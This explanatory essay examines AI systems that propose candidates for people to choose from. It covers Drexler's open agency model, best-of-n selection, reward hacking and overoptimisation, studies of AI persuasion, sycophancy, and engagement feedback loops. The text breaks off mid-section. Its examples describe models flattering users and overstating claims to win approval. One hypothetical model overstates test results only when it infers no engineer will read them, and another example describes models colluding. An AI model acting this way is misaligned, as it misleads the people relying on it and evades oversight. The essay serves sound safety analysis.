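# Selection pressure versus learned incentives in AI systems that propose and let people choose

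## What is a propose-and-select system, and when does a proposer learn from being chosen?

In a propose-and-select system, an AI model (the proposer) writes several candidate answers or plans, and a chooser picks one. The chooser is usually a person, though a second model often stands in for one. For example, someone who asks an image generator for four pictures and keeps the best is a chooser. People who work on AI safety are interested in this arrangement because it leaves the decision with humans, since even a very capable proposer can't make anything happen until a chooser accepts a candidate.

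Some of the mistakes people make when choosing are systematic. If they tend to prefer a confident plan to an accurate one, confident plans will win. Their choice may only filter what the proposer wrote, or it may also be fed back to the proposer and change what it writes next. People often say that the system has an "incentive" to persuade in both cases, which obscures a difference that matters a good deal for how the system goes wrong.

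### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) presents this arrangement as a safety proposal. The essay argues against picturing advanced AI as a "unitary agent" that holds its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, and instead divides the work among several roles. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and write many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people select one. Separate agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitor the results and guide revisions. In principle, a very capable model could fill any of these roles.

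Drexler expected this to be safer than a unitary agent. A unitary agent may defend its goals against change, and people may get only one chance to set them, whereas people can change a planning model's goal by writing a new prompt. A unitary agent can also keep its plan to itself, but a proposer has to write its plan down for another component to act on, and a chooser can reject a poorly explained plan. Limits on time and money leave less room for open-ended schemes. Alignment, the match between what a system does and what people intend, will probably be imperfect, and Drexler argued that separated roles and small steps make the imperfections less catastrophic.

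The argument does not depend on proposers being honest. When Drexler restated it in his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he treated every component as if it might deceive. He relied on several different proposers, critics that could each expose a misleading answer on their own, and narrow channels of communication between them.

One objection to Drexler's LessWrong post shows the difference between filtering proposals and teaching the proposer. A commenter doubted that generating proposals and selecting among them contributes much to the result. Even if people could look through four billion proposals, a generous upper limit, picking one would convey only about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, about their preferences, because four billion is about 2 to the power 32. A plan for a serious task takes kilobytes at the least, so nearly everything in the winning plan comes from the proposer.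 The commenter suggested showing people two drafts at a time and feeding each choice back to the proposer. Four billion drafts would then give two billion comparisons, and two billion bits.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the information people give by choosing. People also express their wishes in the prompt, and Drexler's argument depends more on separating planning from action than on conveying preferences through a vote. The remedy also has a drawback that the comment didn't mention. Two billion verdicts would give a proposer a lot of information about what choosers like, including what they like by mistake.

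### A town's flood defences, and how a model comes to write them

As a running example, suppose a town council asks a model for plans to protect its riverside from floods. The model writes ten, and the councillors pick one. Nearly all of the model's plans fairly describe how well engineers have tested the recommended barrier, but one in a thousand calls the barrier proven when it has been through only a few trials. The councillors can't check test records, and they like reassurance.

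The figure of one in a thousand is the base rate, meaning how often the proposer produces a given kind of answer before anyone selects. The proposer has a base rate because a language model writes by sampling. The model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which give a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. The model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An overstated flood plan therefore has a small but definite probability, and the same request can produce it on one try and a fair plan on the next. Neither drawing a plan nor deleting it changes the weights.

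Training changes a model's weights. In pre-training, developers adjust them until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on narrower material, such as good answers to questions. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares outputs from before and after the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, continued with George W. Bush's name and then fragments of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages, answered in two tidy sentences.

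Fine-tuning on examples requires someone to write them, while reinforcement learning requires only a score for each output, called the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Games have built-in scores but flood plans don't, and people find it much easier to say which of two plans they prefer than to write the ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences to produce the score. Lambert describes three steps: developers train a model that can follow requests, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the first model against the reward model's scores.

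A reward model is a model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The usual recipe, as Liu and colleagues describe it, gives each answer a score *r* and supposes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Two plans with equal scores would each win half the time, and a plan that scores 2 would beat a plan that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The choices are the only evidence, and nothing in the data marks a preference as an error, so if councillors regularly prefer the plan that overstates its tests, the reward model will learn to score overstatement highly. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained hard against such scores may exploit their weaknesses, which is why developers commonly add a penalty for drifting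 far from the model they started with.

### Where the choice can go

Say that an overstated plan turns up among the ten and the councillors pick it.

Under selection alone, the nine losing plans are discarded and the proposer's weights stay the same. When the chooser draws *n* candidates from one model and keeps the one that scores highest, the method is called best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, classes it as a method for use after training, since the generating model's weights do not change. Drexler's restatement recommends this arrangement, with fixed models applied to one problem after another, so that each answer is in effect a "history-blind, single-move" decision. His concern was collusion, which is easier among systems that meet repeatedly and can observe one another's moves. Being history-blind also keeps a proposer from learning anything about the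 council, so its thousandth set of flood plans comes from the same probabilities as its first. Choosing can still make overstated plans more common among the winners than among the drafts, though only up to a limit that depends on the base rate and the number of drafts.

The council's software might instead keep notes on past choices and add them to the prompt before the next request. The notes might record that in March the councillors preferred the plan that stressed a proven barrier and turned down two that dwelt on uncertainty. This is selection feedback to a fixed proposer, one whose weights do not change in response to the choices. The notes still change the probabilities of what the model writes, because they are part of the text it continues. Deleting them restores the old base rate.

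In the remaining arrangement, the developers use the choices to update the weights, which makes the model a trained proposer. The shorter method is to gather the winning plans and fine-tune on them. *RewardBench 2* describes a common version called rejection sampling, in which developers sample many answers, rank them with a reward model and keep the best for further training. RLHF is a longer method. Either method can change the base rate itself. If it rises to one in a hundred, it rises for every town that uses the model, including towns whose councillors never chose anything and might have been harder to persuade.

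The councillors do the same thing in all three arrangements. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build a set of preferences for training is to sample several responses from one model and have a person or another model mark which it prefers. The council's pick already has this form, so it becomes training data once somebody saves it for that purpose. However, a scorer that works well as a filter may not work well in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

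These arrangements overlap in practice. A proposer with frozen weights may well have gone through RLHF earlier, and Drexler acknowledged in a footnote that RLHF could help fit models to their roles. "Fixed" therefore means that the choices under discussion don't change the proposer. The one plan in a thousand that overstates its tests could itself result from training on what earlier choosers liked.

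### Three things called an incentive

A local reporter finds out about the barrier and writes that the model "had an incentive" to oversell it. The reporter might be making any of three claims.

The reporter could mean that the plan survived selection. The model wrote ten plans, one happened to overstate the tests, and that one won because it reassured people. The batch and the councillors fully explain this outcome. The reporter could also mean that the model has a habit, because training on earlier choices has left it more likely to describe barriers as proven, whoever is asking. A lasting change like this, which makes answers more convincing without making them more correct, is learned persuasion. Or the reporter could mean that the model aimed at approval. In approval-seeking, something in the model's computation represents what these councillors will approve of and shapes the plan, so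 a different estimate of the councillors would have produced a different plan.

People easily confuse these meanings. One commenter on Drexler's post worried that even if each component were mostly aligned, the system would be under "optimization pressure against alignment", for instance towards larger budgets. Another replied that the pressure ran the other way, because humans who catch a model deceiving them will stop using it. The reply compared each model to a prisoner under separate questioning who faces execution if caught in a lie. But dropping a model is selection, while a prisoner who fears execution has a motive to avoid being caught. Dropping deceptive models gives the remaining ones such a motive only if they learn of it, through a prompt or through training, and already have an aim that being dropped would prevent them from achieving. Drexler's own wording invites the same confusion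 when he writes of models that "compete" to propose plans. Fixed models that never learn the result compete only in the sense that people choose some of their plans over others.

A council would find it hard to tell the three apart. The plans they produce can be identical, and even a long run of decisions may not reveal the difference. For example, three towns might each ask for ten drafts at a time.

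In Ashford, the model's weights are fixed, one draft in a thousand is overstated, and the councillors pick an overstated plan whenever they see one. The chance that a batch of ten drafts contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^10, so just under 1% of the adopted plans are overstated. Brookhaven's model has been trained on past choices and now overstates in one draft out of a hundred. Its councillors have grown wary of big claims and pick more or less at random, so 1% of their adopted plans are overstated. In Carrow, the model overstates the tests in all ten drafts whenever the request suggests that no engineer will read them. This happens in one request out of a hundred, so 1% of the adopted plans are again overstated.

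The discarded drafts distinguish Ashford from the other two, because only one in a thousand of its drafts is overstated, compared with one in a hundred of theirs. This is a practical reason to keep rejected drafts. Counting overstated drafts isn't enough to tell Brookhaven from Carrow. Carrow's come in clusters, which is a clue, and an investigator could also change what the prompt implies about the reader and see whether the claims about testing change too. Even then, a habit triggered by certain phrases could look like an aim, and finding out whether trained proposers aim at approval requires experiments on the models themselves.

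Reading the plan more carefully does not solve this problem. Drexler argued in a later comment that people need to be able to interpret proposals but have less need to understand the processes that develop them. That may be right for a council deciding whether to build a particular barrier, since a good critic with access to the test records would catch a false statement about tests in any of the three towns. But a developer who has to stop it happening again needs to understand the process. Ashford needs better checking before the vote, or fewer drafts. Better checking would help Brookhaven too, but its model would keep writing overstated plans at ten times the old rate until somebody retrained it. In Carrow, a check that the model can detect from the prompt might only show the investigator which requests the model treats as unwatched.

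## How far can choosing alone push answers towards persuasion?

Ashford's council adopts overstated plans about ten times as often as its model writes them, even though the model's weights never change. How much further choosing alone could raise that rate depends on how many drafts the council chooses from and how often the model writes overstated ones.

### The n-fold limit

Suppose a chooser draws *n* drafts from a model and keeps one. An overstated plan can win only if at least one draft is overstated. If each draft has probability *p* of being overstated, the chance of that is at most *np*. The same reasoning applies to any kind of answer, so choosing among *n* drafts makes it at most *n* times as common as it was in the model's own writing. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same limit for individual answers,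 where best-of-*n* never returns an answer with more than *n* times its original probability. The limit holds whether the chooser is gullible or careful, because the argument assumes nothing about the chooser.

Rare answers that always win come close to the limit. The calculation that gave just under 1% for Ashford's ten drafts works for any number of drafts *n* and any base rate *p*. If the model writes each draft independently, the council adopts an overstated plan with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this probability for three base rates.

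| Base rate | 2 drafts | 16 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 16 drafts and a base rate of one in a thousand, the council adopts an overstated plan about once in 63 decisions, roughly 16 times the base rate. In the other 62, none of the drafts is overstated, so the councillors' weakness has no effect. If the model never writes a certain kind of plan, choosing cannot produce one.

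The limit offers little reassurance in two situations. The first is when *n* is large. Once *n* is bigger than 1/*p*, the product *np* passes 100% and the limit rules out nothing. Half of the winners will be overstated when *n* is about 0.7/*p*, or roughly 700 drafts for Ashford's model. No council reads 700 plans, but a reward model standing in for the council could easily score that many, and researchers often test best-of-n with hundreds of drafts.

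The other situation is a high base rate, and the rate depends on how broadly one describes the answers. A false statement that a barrier is proven may appear in one draft out of a thousand, while a confident tone or a missing paragraph about maintenance costs may appear in one out of five. Persuasiveness is also a matter of degree, and the most reassuring tenth of a model's drafts has a base rate of 10% by definition. Councillors who always pick the most reassuring of 16 drafts will get one from that top tenth 81% of the time. So the limit protects a chooser well against rare lies but hardly at all against a slant that is already common in the model's drafts.

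Choosing in stages also raises the limit. If the councillors pick one of 16 outlines, and then one of 16 full texts written from that outline, a given combination of outline and text can become up to 256 times as common as it would be without selection. The model learns nothing between the two choices and only continues from the outline they selected.

### How far the answers move overall

The n-fold limit applies to each kind of answer separately. Researchers usually describe the overall shift with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. It is the average, over the answers that win, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

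For best-of-n the result is simple. Rank everything the model might write by how much the chooser likes it, and let *u* be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The winner of *n* drafts lands below *u* only if all *n* drafts do, which happens with probability *u*^*n*, so the winner's position has the density *n·u*^(*n*−1). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work with this density. Its logarithm is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and the average of log *u* among winners is −1/*n*. The divergence is therefore

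log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

with natural logarithms and assuming no ties. It comes to 0.19 for two drafts, 1.8 for 16 and 3.6 for 100, so it grows slowly, by at most 0.69 with each doubling.

The divergence measures how easily someone who knew both sets of probabilities could tell, from the answers alone, that a chooser had selected them. According to the objection to Drexler's post, picking one proposal out of four billion conveys about 32 bits, but the correct figure, the divergence for four billion drafts, is about 30.6 bits.

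The divergence is an incomplete measure of danger because it does not depend on what the chooser prefers. It is 1.8 whether engineers pick the soundest of 16 plans or councillors pick the most soothing one. It is also an average, so a very rare kind of answer can become 16 times as common while adding little to it. A small divergence is evidence that the adopted plans still look like the model's ordinary work, but whether choosing improved them depends on how well the chooser's ranking matches real quality.

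### Why more drafts can make the winner worse

A chooser with good judgement should want as many drafts as possible. With flawed judgement, extra drafts help at first and then do harm.

A made-up case shows why. Suppose the councillors rank drafts by how reassuring they are, and a draft's real quality equals its position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, except that the top 5% reassure people with false claims and have a quality of 0. A single random draft then has an average quality of 0.45. The best of four averages 0.62, because the ranking usually leads the councillors to a good plan. The best of 16 averages 0.39, which is worse than taking the first draft the model writes, and the best of 50 averages 0.07. The councillors' judgement stays the same, but as *n* grows, the winning draft is more likely to come from the misleading top 5%.

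Economists call a version of this the winner's curse. In an auction where every bidder estimates what an oil field is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated. Similarly, when one draft scores highest out of many, its score is probably too high. AI researchers use the terms reward hacking or overoptimisation when the drafts a reward model scores highest are worse than others it scores lower.

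Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model's judgments as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on them. Then they selected answers with the small models and scored those answers with the large one. Under best-of-n, the gain in true score was close to *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence described above and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises with *d*, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls.

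Khalaf and colleagues asked whether that shape is an accident. They proved that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the average true quality has at most one turning point as *n* increases. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so someone who has found a peak knows that there isn't a better one further on. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result, because quality keeps rising if the scores are a good enough guide at the top of the ranking.

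These experiments use one reward model to grade another, which leaves open whether the curve would look the same against a real standard. Arithmetic problems have right answers, so Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, could count correct solutions. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 solutions to each problem, and an openly available reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at 512 solutions. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By then the reward model was passing over correct answers that must have been among the 512.

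The two collapses differ greatly in size, and the shape of the curve does not predict where it peaks. Even if quality improves from two drafts to eight, it may not keep improving at sixteen.

### Judging by win rate

Theorists had concluded from this pattern that best-of-n is a poor method. Huang, Block, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that it falls short of the best achievable result when success means a high average true score. Sriraman and Block revisited the question with another measure, partly because nobody observes a true score, only which of two answers people say they prefer.

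Their measure is the win rate: the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the original model, counting ties as half a win. They describe the scorer's quality in the same terms. Let ε be the rate at which the scorer and the truth disagree about a pair of ordinary answers from the model. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of a target model's by no more than about

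*n* · ε · log(1/ε) + (what *n* drafts miss),

leaving out constant factors. The second term covers good answers that the target model writes often and the original model writes too rarely for *n* drafts to supply. It shrinks as *n* grows. The first term is the reward hacking, and it grows in proportion to *n*.

The n-fold limit explains that growth. If the scorer misjudges 1% of ordinary pairs, and choosing makes any kind of answer at most *n* times as common, then misjudged cases can make up at most 16% of the comparisons involving the best of 16 drafts. With 100 drafts, they could make up all of the comparisons. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only draws samples and scores them can achieve a much higher win rate than best-of-n with a well-chosen *n*. This helps to explain why developers keep using best-of-n despite earlier unfavourable theoretical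 results.

The change of measure matters more for persuasion than for arithmetic. Sriraman and Block point out that in practice the "ground truth" is whatever a person or a strong language model prefers. If the councillors are the standard, a plan that wrongly calls the barrier proven wins its comparisons fairly and has an excellent win rate. The theory describes the damage from a scorer that departs from people's judgement. To apply it where people's judgement departs from the truth, one has to make the truth the standard and treat people as the flawed scorer. The mathematics stays the same, but ε is much harder to measure, because somebody has to find out how often councillors prefer the worse of two plans.

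### Repairs

The simplest repair is to stop at the peak, which Khalaf and colleagues find with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of drafts, each scored by both the flawed scorer and a trusted judge, and it solves for the *n* beyond which the trusted score stops improving. For the made-up council, where the top 5% of drafts are worthless, the solution is 3.9, so the best number of drafts is four.

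Soft best-of-n is a gentler way of choosing. The chooser picks a draft at random, with odds that rise with its score. An adjustable setting controls how steeply the odds rise, from giving every draft an equal chance to always picking the top-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a scorer they had made wrong about only the top 5%. With about 50 drafts or more, tuned soft best-of-n gave an average true score 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring draft. A related method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of drafts instead of a fixed one and reaches nearly the best possible trade-off between score and divergence with only one setting to tune.

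All of this tuning depends on the trusted judge, for which Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger and more expensive model. For flood plans, the judge would have to be someone with access to the test records, since one as easily reassured as the councillors would choose the wrong setting.

Sriraman and Block's repair needs no trusted scores, but somebody still has to choose a number, *M*. The chooser draws any number of drafts, keeps the top 1/*M* of them, and picks one of those at random. However many drafts there are, no answer can become more than about *M* times as common as it was originally. Suppose Ashford used a reward model to rank 1,000 drafts. Taking the top one gives an overstated plan 63% of the time. Taking one at random from the top 100 (*M* = 10) gives an overstated plan about 1% of the time, because only one or two of those 100 or so drafts are bad. When the scorer is right,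 this method loses a little quality, since the winner comes from somewhere in the top tenth instead of the very top.

Yu and colleagues instead penalise unusual answers, using a method they call caution. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts much less accurately on unusual answers, so they treat its error as a sign that the reward model's score is unreliable and subtract it from the score. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers at the best number of drafts and then at 512 drafts.

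| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K answers. Used alone, it still prevented almost all of the fall on BigBench-Hard, but less than half of the fall on MATH-500. On both tests it worked best with the reward model switched off, so that the chooser took the most typical answer in the batch.

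Favoring typical answers is reasonable when bad answers are rare. Ashford's overstated plan is one draft in a thousand, and a penalty on unusual drafts would probably remove it. The same penalty would not remove a slant that most drafts share, and it might discard the few drafts that lack it. Sriraman and Block's shortlist has the same weakness because it also keeps the winners close to what the model usually writes, so both methods depend on the model's usual answers being acceptable.

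### An experiment on persuading people

None of the research described so far measured persuasion. The largest experiment that did is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings, in points, between people who had such a conversation and a control group who did not.

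In one part of their experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared training a model to choose replies with training a model to write them. For the first method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the language model wrote a set of candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. They report using 12 candidates per turn in the second of their three studies and 20 in the third. For the second method, they fine-tuned the language models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations so that the models would copy what had worked. They tested each method alone, both together and neither on two Meta models whose weights outsiders can change, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

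| Change to the open models | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Without either method, a conversation with these models moved people by 7.3 points, so choosing among replies increased the effect by about a third. Combining it with fine-tuning gave no significant extra benefit. Choosing among replies made the small model roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far bigger and more expensive system.

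The filter helped well-known commercial models much less. Averaged over GPT-3.5, versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. It added nothing in the second study (−0.08) and 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy training by developers makes these models' replies resemble one another, so the filter has little variation to select from. This fits the mathematics, since the best of 20 nearly identical drafts is hardly better than any one of them. The third study also used more candidates and a partly different set of models, so the difference between the two studies cannot be attributed to any single cause.

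The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on what a filter could do. They gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies in its prompt, such as telling stories or offering facts, and the filter compared only replies written under the same strategy. A filter that could also choose between strategies would have had more varied replies to choose from.

The gains are small compared with the theoretical limit. Conversations averaged seven turns, so choosing among 12 candidates at each turn could make a particular sequence of replies up to 12^7, or about 36 million, times as common. In practice, the filter moved people by two points. A reward model can't predict very precisely what will change a stranger's mind about housing policy, and most people don't move far whatever they read. The quality of the scorer, the variety of the drafts and people's reluctance to change their minds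 seem to limit persuasion much more than the n-fold limit does.

### What the filter favoured

Accuracy fell although nobody had asked for false claims. The researchers had a model with web access rate the accuracy of all 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

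The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in the conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The filter picked replies with more claims, raising the count per conversation by 1.15 in the open models and by 0.32 in the commercial models of the third study, which is consistent with the smaller gain in persuasion there. Replies with more claims also tended to contain a larger share of wrong claims.

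That leaves two explanations for the errors. People might find false claims especially convincing, or a model that makes more claims might also make more false ones. The researchers tested this by telling one version of Llama 3.1 405B to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary information prompt, but it was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). The researchers also found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. The evidence therefore favours the second explanation. For the councillors, this would mean that an inaccurate plan may beat an honest one because it contains more figures.

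Other methods increased persuasion at least as much as choosing did. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, after further training by OpenAI whose details outsiders don't know, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The size of that gain in persuasion is a reason to look closely at training.

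### Where the learning sat

The Llama models' weights were the same with the filter as without it, so the filtered models had not themselves learned to persuade. The learning took place in the reward model, which was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and the changes of mind that followed.

This setup involved some learning as well as selection, because a reward model chose among the proposer's answers on the basis of what had moved earlier participants. The proposer never received that information. Participants talked to the system and rated their own opinions, but did not choose the answers. A council that picks its own plans has no such selector unless its software starts to rank drafts by what councillors liked last time. In that case, the drafts at the top of the list will be the product of learning even though the writer is fixed, and an investigator who examined only the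 writer's weights would find no sign of it.

Fine-tuning proposer models on successful persuasion made them slightly more accurate and barely more persuasive, contrary to what most people would expect. This method copies past winners, which is a mild way to train a proposer on choices. Repeated rounds of training on fresh choices could have a different effect.

### Persuasion before any choosing

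The models in those experiments included several of the most advanced available in May 2025. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human experts in 18,978 conversations. They built the persuaders by prompting these commercial models to provide information, the strategy that had worked best before. The paper attributes the results to the speed and volume of the models' writing, and does not attribute any of them to choosing between candidate replies.

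The prompted models were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. They were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. The effects on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later.

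The n-fold limit gives less reassurance if a proposer's ordinary answers are already this persuasive. The base rate of persuasive answers is then high, and a chooser who gets a single draft faces most of the persuasion that a chooser with 20 drafts would face. The small gain from filtering commercial models in 2025 also suggests this.

In one condition, the researchers made the models write at a human pace, about 55 words per message instead of 294. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This suggests that limiting the length of proposals may reduce persuasion more than limiting their number, at least when the proposer is a strong model.

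The experiment also suggests that people are poor at detecting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The councillors in the running example, who will have to live behind the barrier, might check more carefully than online volunteers in short conversations with strangers. But they can't see the test records, and these results suggest that reading attentively would not make up for that.

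### When the more persuasive answer is the truer one

Selecting for persuasion can lead towards the truth, as Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a long passage, which they could read, and a judge who could not read it decided which answer was right. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker language models reached 76%, compared with 48%.

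The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, partly through best-of-n, in which a debater wrote several arguments and the system kept the one a model rated most convincing. They used no information about which answer was correct, but the judges became more accurate. Evidently the debater with the true answer gained more from the selection than the debater with the false one.

A true answer is usually easier to defend when someone is attacking it. The debaters could also quote the passage, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had some verified evidence. Participants in both sets of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments heard from only one side and had nothing at hand to check the claims against. In terms of the curves that Khalaf and colleagues describe, persuasiveness in the debates was a good enough guide to the truth for quality to keep rising as selection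 grew stronger, whereas selecting for persuasion in the political conversations led to more errors.

A council that asks one model for ten plans is closer to the political conversations, because the model argues for each plan without disputing the others' claims about the tests. If a second model wrote an attack on each plan and could cite the test records, the arrangement would be closer to the debates, and picking the most convincing plan might become sensible. But the answers to Khan and colleagues' questions were in the passage, while even the most convincing debater may not know whether a barrier will survive the next fifty winters.

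## Can a proposer whose weights never change still adapt to its chooser?

A model with fixed weights can still write different plans for different councils, because its output also depends on the prompt. The model was trained before the council began using it, and a developer chose to release it rather than another model. People's choices can influence the plans through the prompt, the earlier training, or the release decision, even if nobody trains the model on the council's own votes.

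### Habits from earlier choosers

Developers usually train an assistant with RLHF before release, so earlier choosers have already influenced a model that is new to Ashford. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for that influence in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by testing for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of the truth. The assistants were more positive about an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong guess from the user, even a very hesitant one, reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was the worst affected.

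The assistants had no record of the user, but they tended to agree with users in general, so one sentence about what the user thought was enough to produce an answer that suited that user. Ashford's model could do the same if a councillor mentions in the request that the town is keen on a barrier.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of the habit in 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data collected by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful answers.

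The researchers then tested which answers a reward model would select. A version of Claude 1.3 wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Choosing from more responses made the winning answers less likely to adopt the user's wrong beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. However, the same reward model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring, so its ordinary scores did not make full use of its ability to detect sycophancy.

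In a harder test, the researchers told the Claude 1.3 model to agree convincingly with people's misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each one. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer still ended up with a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. The reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so in roughly half of all cases it picked one even though a correction was available.

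Later work found only a weak preference for agreement in the data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded users' claims as well as the answers, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. In most pairs of answers in the three datasets they studied, either the two were equally agreeable or the contest between them was close to even. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

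The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right, which makes it less worrying, but it also appeared where the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points on Chatbot Arena and trailed slightly in Community Alignment. The habits a model learns may therefore depend a good deal on whose choices it is trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so their results don't show how much of such a preference a model would learn.

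### When the prompt records what won

A proposer with fixed weights can also adapt after its release if the software shows it which proposals succeeded. For example, a model might write posts for a social media account. The software publishes each post, counts the likes and replies, adds the post and its score to the prompt, and asks for another that will do better. Because the prompt now contains a successful example, the model tends to write something similar and a little stronger. If angry posts get more replies, the examples in the prompt become angrier, and so do the new posts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives this kind of escalation, in which posts become more toxic to gain engagement, as an example of how feedback loops go wrong.

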